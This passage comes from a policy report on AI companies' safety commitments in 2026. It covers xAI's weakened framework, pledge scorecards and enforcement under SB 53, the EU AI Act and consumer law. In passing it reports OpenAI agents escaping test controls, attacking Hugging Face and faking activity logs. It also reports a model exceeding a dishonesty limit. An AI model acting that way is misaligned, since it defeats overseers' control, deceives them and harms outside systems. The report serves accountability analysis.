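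xAI kept the numerical limits in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a December version written to comply with a new California law. It removed them from the version that took effect on June 30 (xAI, 2026). The table compares the texts.

| Subject | August and December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No number; xAI must judge the risk "acceptable" |
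| Dishonesty on MASK | Less than 1 in 2 | No number; xAI must judge the risk "acceptable" |
| Staff who think xAI is ignoring the framework | May report it anonymously, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation", with no mention of anonymity or protection |
| Theft of models | Security against non-state attackers | A security goal that also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers |

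The new version adds the risk of mass manipulation and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also explicitly states that xAI will release a model only if the risks are acceptable. But xAI decides what is acceptable, so the kind of breach that outsiders caught in August 2025 would now be very hard to show. xAI's revisions are the clearest example of a company making its commitments vaguer.

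The weaker wording on staff reports matters more at xAI than it would elsewhere, because no outside trustee or committee is known to check management there. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer has sued xAI, claiming it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and bias. No court has ruled on his claim.

### One man with 82% of the votes

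SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, which left Musk with 82.4% of the votes, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026).

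Musk is the company's chief executive and chairs its board. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says he can elect a majority of the directors through his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and the rest as long as he holds most of the combined vote. If the directors tried to dismiss him over a safety warning, he could replace them. Anthropic's founders can't remove the trust's directors, so Dario Amodei's position is much less secure than Musk's.

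SpaceX's shareholders also can do little to challenge the company in court or at the annual meeting. Before the share sale, SOC Investment Group objected to Musk's voting power, to mandatory arbitration of disputes and to the large stake investors need to submit a proposal. It warned that these terms would remove "seemingly all of the accountability mechanisms" of modern corporate governance, according to the National Law Review. SpaceX went ahead with the sale, and investors bought $75 billion of shares.

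State governments have been harder to ignore. Around the turn of the year, Grok produced sexualised images of real people on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it made about three million in ten days, including some 23,000 of children. Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX in November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). They allege that the platform knowingly failed to block such images while advertising robust protections (O'Shei, 2026, *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*).

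New Mexico went further on December 1 and sued Musk personally along with his companies. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state accuses the companies of ignoring years of warnings. The states still have to prove their claims, and they sued about ten months after the uproar began. But a personal lawsuit is one of the few kinds of pressure that Musk's voting power can't block.

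### Did OpenAI and Anthropic do better?

OpenAI's structure has a clear advantage over those of Google, Meta and xAI. Its Safety and Security Committee has formally requested two delays, and no comparable body at the other three companies is known to have delayed a model. OpenAI must also notify California before it changes its mission, while xAI dropped its public benefit status without announcing it.

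There is less evidence that Anthropic's structure has made a difference. The company dropped its pause commitment much as Google dropped its weapons pledge, by openly revising the document that contained it. Anthropic was more candid, explaining its change at far greater length, but the trust may have had little to do with that.

Anthropic and Google differ most sharply over military work. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use when the Pentagon demanded their removal, whereas Google had dropped its own pledge a year earlier. But as far as is known, Amodei, not the trustees, decided to refuse the Pentagon's demand. A Google chief executive with the same convictions and the founders' support could also have refused, because no outside investor could have removed him.

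Founders' voting control can therefore help safety as well as harm it. Zuckerberg could hold back a profitable model for a year and keep his job, which few chief executives of large companies could count on. But nobody can make him do it, or make him explain why he didn't.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because much of what is known about its failures came from Musk's lawsuit, in which its directors and executives testified under oath. Nobody has questioned Google's leaders in court about Gemini 2.5 Pro, or xAI's about the coding model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty, and both companies' records might look worse if somebody did.

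## Pledges to governments and the outsiders who score them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have signed three joint safety pledges to governments since 2023, and xAI has signed two of them. None of the three included a penalty or gave an official the job of checking compliance, so academics and campaign groups have done most of the checking. Still, a pledge to a government ought to be harder to drop than a company's own policy, because the government could respond by regulating.

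| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 29, 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies from several continents | 6 American companies |
| Main duty | Eight promises on testing, security and openness | Publish a safety framework and keep to its risk limits | Four layers of controls and audits |
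| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework | Apparently none |
| Penalty | None | None | None |
| What happened next | An executive order, since withdrawn | The leading American developers published frameworks; Z.ai did not | OpenAI announced four embedded evaluators |

### From the White House to Seoul

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the first pledge on July 21, 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study AI's risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

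The July text compared a new model with the best in the industry, which left a loophole for companies slightly behind the leader. The September text closed that loophole, at least for the companies that signed it, by comparing a new model with the company's own most advanced one.

Michigan Public (2023) reported that the White House had no exact plan for holding companies to account if they broke their commitments. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser called the rules largely the lowest common denominator and noted that every company could interpret them differently. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the think tank's Paul Scharre welcomed the pledge as a first step but said it had to lead to binding regulation. The executive order that followed did not survive the change of administration, but nobody cancelled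 the companies' commitments, so they arguably still apply on paper.

The Seoul commitments were more demanding. Nine of the White House signatories took part, along with seven newcomers, including xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

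On paper, 16 companies made a pause commitment in May 2024, but each set its own thresholds and could avoid a pause by setting them high.

The deadline made some failures easy to see. xAI had only a draft framework by February 2025 and then missed its own date for a final version. Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies. No government is known to have acted on these failures.

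### The accord of September 2026

The third pledge followed a run of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached systems outside their tests. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia (Sundar Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page of text and a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

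1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The company works with an independent body that assesses whether the controls work.
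4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the signatories committed to them regardless.

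Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way, but a bank also answers to a regulator that can fine it. The accord names no penalty and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. The threat of those agencies may deter criminals who misuse a model, but it does nothing about a company that skips its audit. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

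The people involved disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as "mission accomplished". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, found it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

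The board committee is probably the best part of the accord. OpenAI's directors in 2023 depended on Sam Altman for information about safety reviews, and a committee that hears directly from auditors would have given them another source. But the committee's value depends on who controls the board. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Musk can replace any director who wants to act on an auditor's warning against his wishes.

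There is little evidence of compliance since September. OpenAI announced its four embedded evaluators seven weeks after the signing. A team from METR had been in Anthropic's offices since August. Both companies also had a committee of directors responsible for safety before they signed, so the accord committed them to little that was new. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia do not appear to have named an outside auditor under the accord, though it seems to set no deadline for doing so.

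The administration has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of June 2. It hasn't published the framework, so the public can't hold companies to its terms. In a letter of September 9, a coalition that included the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

The newest joint pledge is public but vague. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the principles call for things like "a human-centred approach", which almost any company could claim to have.

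### Thirty points for the 2023 promises

In August 2025, Jennifer Wang and three co-authors published the first full check of the White House commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero for the rest. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

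Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. That is a fairly low rate for yes-or-no questions about public documents, and Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

OpenAI came first. The table shows how it got its score.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | What it missed |
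|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Labelling AI audio and images | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | Limitations; appropriate uses |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Empowering its trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |
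| **Total** | **25 of 30 (83%)** | |

Public reporting counts for more than twice as much as the security of model weights in the published score, only because the White House wrote more sentences about it. Weighting all eight commitments equally would raise OpenAI's score to 85% and lower the company average from 53% to 49%. It would also put Microsoft ahead of Google, which now leads 77% to 73%. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little.

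Anthropic scored 80% and Meta 67%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed a year later than most of the others. xAI never signed the 2023 pledge, so it has no score. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. This gap doesn't show that signing early made companies more careful, because the first group included most of the leading developers, which may already have been doing much of what they pledged.

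The security of model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its full table of scores. The gap comes entirely from Palantir, which has no points in the text but all three in the table. On either figure, most of the signatories had published nothing that showed they were protecting their weights as promised. Rewards for reporting flaws were the next weakest area at 34%, which is odd because a company gains nothing from offering a reward that nobody hears about.

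Labelling had the highest average score, 92%, but many companies passed only because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Each of these companies automatically got four of the 30 available points. Apple, which does make such models, got no points for labelling and four points in total.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify compliance. The 2026 accord is a modest improvement by these standards. Whether a company has an outside auditor is easier to check than whether it "protects children". But the accord doesn't specify what the auditor should test or what would count as failing, and the companies don't have to publish the results. Its terms are also the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI.

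### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the pause letter that Musk signed in 2023. About twice a year, it also grades AI companies in an index on how responsibly they are developing AI, which is a broader question than whether they have kept a particular pledge.

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, mostly from public documents and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The experts include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford.

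| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** | **D+ (1.32)** | **F (0.65)** |

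The numbers use the American scale, on which a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, so the drop may reflect a very small change. The overall grade also depends on counting all six areas equally. Without existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, Anthropic would have averaged a B-.

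Grades for existential safety have hardly changed. Fortune (2025) reported only Ds and Fs in the December 2025 edition, and no company got above a D+ in July.

The institute's most important finding on safety commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some cited what competitors might do. Anthropic made its change in the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One reviewer commented in the index that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In its recommendations, the institute urges Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course but makes no similar request of OpenAI or Meta, presumably because the case against the first two is clearer.

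All four companies also signed the Seoul commitments, and none is known to have withdrawn. Anthropic's current policy allows it to go ahead with a dangerous model in some cases where a careless rival is close behind. This is hard to reconcile with its Seoul commitments, unless Anthropic counts a risk as tolerable when a rival would cause it anyway.

OpenAI's C for safety and its 83% for the 2023 White House commitments measure different things. Those commitments required little, so a company could keep most of them and still be poorly prepared for the dangers that worry the institute's panel.

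### Who chooses what counts

Wang and colleagues published all 480 scores with a justification and sources, so a company that objects can point to the exact line it disputes. The index is much harder to check because its seven reviewers each decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of Anthropic's C+ reflects its conduct and how much reflects the reviewers' priorities. Expert judgment does have some advantages, since a good reviewer will not treat a bug bounty as equal to a plan for controlling superintelligence.

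The institute is not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. One panel member, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a campaign group that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement organised by the institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can reasonably refuse to endorse that statement and still test its models carefully.

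These objections matter more for the grades than for the ranking. The study of the 2023 commitments, which used a different method and was not connected to the institute's campaigns, also placed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google well ahead of Meta. But the agreement on these four companies is weaker evidence than it appears, because both rankings rely heavily on what companies publish.

### What companies don't publish

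A company that scored zero in the study of the White House commitments may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that at least one company had published enough to pass each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

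A company's private conduct can be better than its public record shows. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested two delays, which outsiders know about only because its chair testified in Musk's lawsuit. The White House study counts only what a company publishes, so that testimony would not have raised OpenAI's score.

The private version of a company's report can also be less reassuring than the public one, as with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The institute says it must assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation. Its evidence also ends before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI's C grade does not reflect how the company handled the break-in.

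Vague promises create a different problem, because almost any activity can satisfy them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never defined what protecting children required. A stricter scorer could have justified the opposite rule equally well.

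The Seoul commitments are similarly difficult to track. In the AI Safety Index, adherence to them is only one of ten indicators under information sharing. The nonprofit SaferAI has the closest thing to a dedicated tracker with a published method. It rates companies' safety frameworks, the main thing the Seoul signatories promised to produce, on how they identify risks, turn them into measurable thresholds, reduce them, and assign responsibility for them. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, whereas AI Lab Watch, an older tracker by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, had not changed since September 2025.

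Rating companies' safety frameworks shows which companies have made promises specific enough to check, but not whether they keep them. xAI, for example, broke its own numerical limit on dishonesty about a week after publishing it. A useful tracker would record what each company promised and any promises it broke.

### How companies respond to their grades

Companies have disputed some of the tests. Mistral, which got an F and finished last in the July index, told Axios that the approach penalises developers who release their models' weights and let customers add the safety controls that suit them. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as protection against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. But Mistral has yet to publish the full safety framework that the institute recommends, and releasing weights doesn't prevent it from writing one.

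Other companies have assessed their own compliance. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting, and gave points for sharing only when a company had passed on something beyond what it published. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that lists what it has done on each of its voluntary commitments. The page gives critics something specific to check, though it doesn't prove compliance.

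There is little evidence that a low grade changes what a company does. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and noted that more than half had now answered it, after almost no interest at first. He has an obvious reason to think so, and answering a survey is much easier than changing a release process. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not for this one, and its grade fell from a D to an F.

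Meta looks like a better example, since it rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but it may well have been preparing for the law rather than responding to its D grade. The institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

Research on an older index suggests that grades may work less directly. Wang and colleagues cite a study of Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on how they respect users' rights. The study, based on interviews with people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy material. The main audience for Anthropic's C+ may therefore be the legislators and journalists who can ask the company about it, rather than the company itself.

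A second round of scoring for the White House commitments would better test whether being scored changes what companies do. OpenAI missed five specific points in the first round, and some of them, such as publishing a model's limitations, would be easy to fix. If companies had since filled the gaps the researchers identified, but not similar gaps that nobody had publicised, that would be good evidence that scoring made a difference.

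## When a broken safety promise becomes a legal wrong

A safety commitment has legal force mainly when a statute requires the company to keep it, or when the commitment misleads customers or investors. Breaking a public promise is not illegal in itself.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and comply with a frontier safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

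The law doesn't set the standards or methods a framework must contain, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, but it holds the company to whatever it has written. A company must also:

- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
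- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million each.

### Breaking the framework and rewriting it

Suppose the company in the pathogen example has written its three-month delay into its framework. The danger sign appears on March 1, and waiting would cost $400 million.

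In one version of events, the company releases the model on March 10 without changing the framework, and so fails to comply with its own rule. If it also states in its report on the model that it followed the framework, it has made a false statement. The attorney general could recover up to $2 million for these two violations, or 0.5% of what the company saved by not waiting.

In another version, management amends the framework on March 5, so that the company will delay a model only if it considers the risk unacceptable. The company releases the model on March 10 and publishes the new text, with its reasons, on April 4. It has probably broken no rule, because SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, and the justification doesn't have to be a good one. A court might decide that the old text binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the statute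 isn't clear on this.

The company would still be taking a risk if it lied about its reasons. Claiming that new experiments had shown the danger sign to be harmless, when it had never run them, would be a false statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 therefore does little to prevent a change of position, but it penalises a dishonest explanation for one.

xAI's limit on dishonesty shows how much depends on a framework's wording. When xAI broke that limit in August 2025, SB 53 was not yet in force. A similar breach in early 2026 could have led to a penalty, because the limit was still in the framework xAI had written for the new law. Since June 30 there has been no number to break.

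Anthropic has avoided part of the problem by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Breaking the voluntary policy would not automatically violate the law, but lying about it could, because SB 53's ban on false statements covers anything a company says about managing catastrophic risk.

### The first allegation of a breach

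In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop a model with that rating from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

OpenAI denied this, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It said that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that kind of independence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

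OpenAI gave its narrower reading in the safety report it released with the model. The timing makes the clarification less convincing, because the company already had a product that depended on the answer. A sincere belief in this reading, held on reasonable grounds, would be a defence to a charge of making false statements. SB 53 has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework, so a court would still have to decide what the framework's wording meant.

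The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty is publicly known. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law demands so little. His criticism is reasonable, since OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting one sentence before the release.

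### The hack that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face incident revealed a different gap, in what SB 53 requires companies to report. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack. But Jonathan Snow, an official in the state's emergency office, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law.

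The statute's definitions explain why. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but no single attack here caused the required 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The category that comes closest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. Some of OpenAI's agents did fake parts of their activity logs, but the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and whether it did is arguable.

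Snow's answer concerned only the duty to report. OpenAI could still have violated SB 53 if its framework promised safeguards for internal testing and OpenAI didn't provide them.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for attacks on other organisations' systems. It was unclear whether the legislature had time to act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI could have started the monitoring without a law, but it hadn't said whether it would. On September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

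*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with many contributors, defends such a light law on the grounds that AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be wrong. SB 53 instead lets companies design their own precautions and collects evidence for later laws. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but it depends on the state hearing about incidents. The report recommends ensuring that the government gets enough information on serious ones. One contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.

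### New York, the European Union and Washington

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought it close to SB 53. Illinois has passed a similar law.

The main duty under the EU's AI Act applies regardless of what a company has promised. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". A company that rewrote its framework to allow a dangerous release would still have that duty, and the European Commission could find the new version inadequate.

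| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | Due January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |
| Main duty | Follow your own framework | Follow your own framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
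| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's maximum fine is the only one likely to matter to a large developer. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of 3% of that would be about $2 billion, or five times the cost of the delay in the pathogen example. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the European market. But it has had these powers for only four months, and no fine is publicly known.

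A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to show that they comply. Signatories set out which risks they would accept and explain changes to their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which are separate rules.

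American state AI laws could also lose their force. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one. A comprehensive AI bill was still pending in mid-November 2026 despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

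### Employees who report a breach

The attorney general often can't discover that a company has broken its safety framework without help from inside the company. SB 53 bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This burden of proof helps employees considerably, because companies can usually find another reason for a dismissal.

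However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualify. An engineer on another team who noticed a falsified test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

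The law also restricts protection to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators, so it may not have helped Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. Adding embedded evaluators to the list would be an obvious improvement as companies bring in more of them.

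A company can't remove these rights by editing its framework. xAI dropped its promise of anonymous reporting in June 2026, but SB 53 still requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about their reports. Developers must also share the reports with their directors every quarter, except with any director accused in a report.

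### Misleading the public

American law banned companies from deceiving customers long before SB 53. A safety promise can fall under these older laws if it leads people to believe something false about a product.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on one of them against OpenAI. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, served a subpoena at the end of September 2026 and sued on November 16. Attorneys general from other states had written to OpenAI on August 4 about its failure to secure its test environment. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a coalition of 15 states.

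California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and, over several weeks, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered Bonta's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

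OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the suit singled the company out "over a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab". That may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than its rivals', but it doesn't answer the charge that it misled people about that testing. OpenAI would do better to argue that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are too vague to be false. Bonta has yet to prove his claims in court.

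The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The nuisance claim doesn't require a broken promise, since it concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created. The unfair competition law, an older consumer law, may be a bigger threat to an AI company than SB 53, which was written for AI. Its penalties are capped at $2,500 per violation, compared with SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, over its marketing of pelvic mesh.

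The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is looking at similar questions. Curi (2026) first reported, in *Scoop*, that it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The details come from one unnamed source, although the FTC had already confirmed the investigation. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

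To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. That is easier for a claim like "your data is safe with our agent" than for a promise to pause at some future level of capability, which few subscribers have read. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. A first case would therefore cost an AI company little at first, but the order could turn vague assurances into enforceable terms.

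### Misleading investors

A safety statement in an S-1 carries more legal risk than the same statement in a blog post, because investors who bought the shares can sue over a material falsehood in the S-1 without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

Careful drafting removes much of this risk. Courts treat "we take safety seriously" as a boast that no sensible investor would rely on, and clear warnings can protect a company whose predictions turn out wrong. But a warning doesn't help if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the company already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. If OpenAI sells shares to the public, it would be unwise to warn only that its agents "could" escape control if any already have.

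Investors can recover only financial losses, and under the rules for an S-1, only the part of a loss below the offering price counts. Someone who paid $111.50 for an Anthropic share on its first day of trading would have no claim under those rules until the price fell below the $83 offering price. Releasing a dangerous model early might well push the price up. Shareholders would then have no loss to sue over, and the people the model endangered would have no claim under securities law. These rules therefore encourage Anthropic to describe its safety work accurately and to promise little in its S-1, but they don't require it to put safety ahead of profit.

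### When the chief executive is liable

SB 53's penalties fall on the developer, so a chief executive who orders a breach normally pays nothing under that law. Consumer and securities laws can reach individuals:

- **Consumer deception:** under federal law, an executive can be liable for taking part in a deceptive practice, or for having the power to stop it. The FTC must also show some knowledge to recover money.
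- **An S-1:** executives who sign it, and all the directors, are liable for material errors unless they can show that they investigated reasonably and believed the statements.
- **Securities fraud:** an executive can be liable for a false statement anywhere, including an interview, if it misled investors and the executive knew it was false or was reckless about it.

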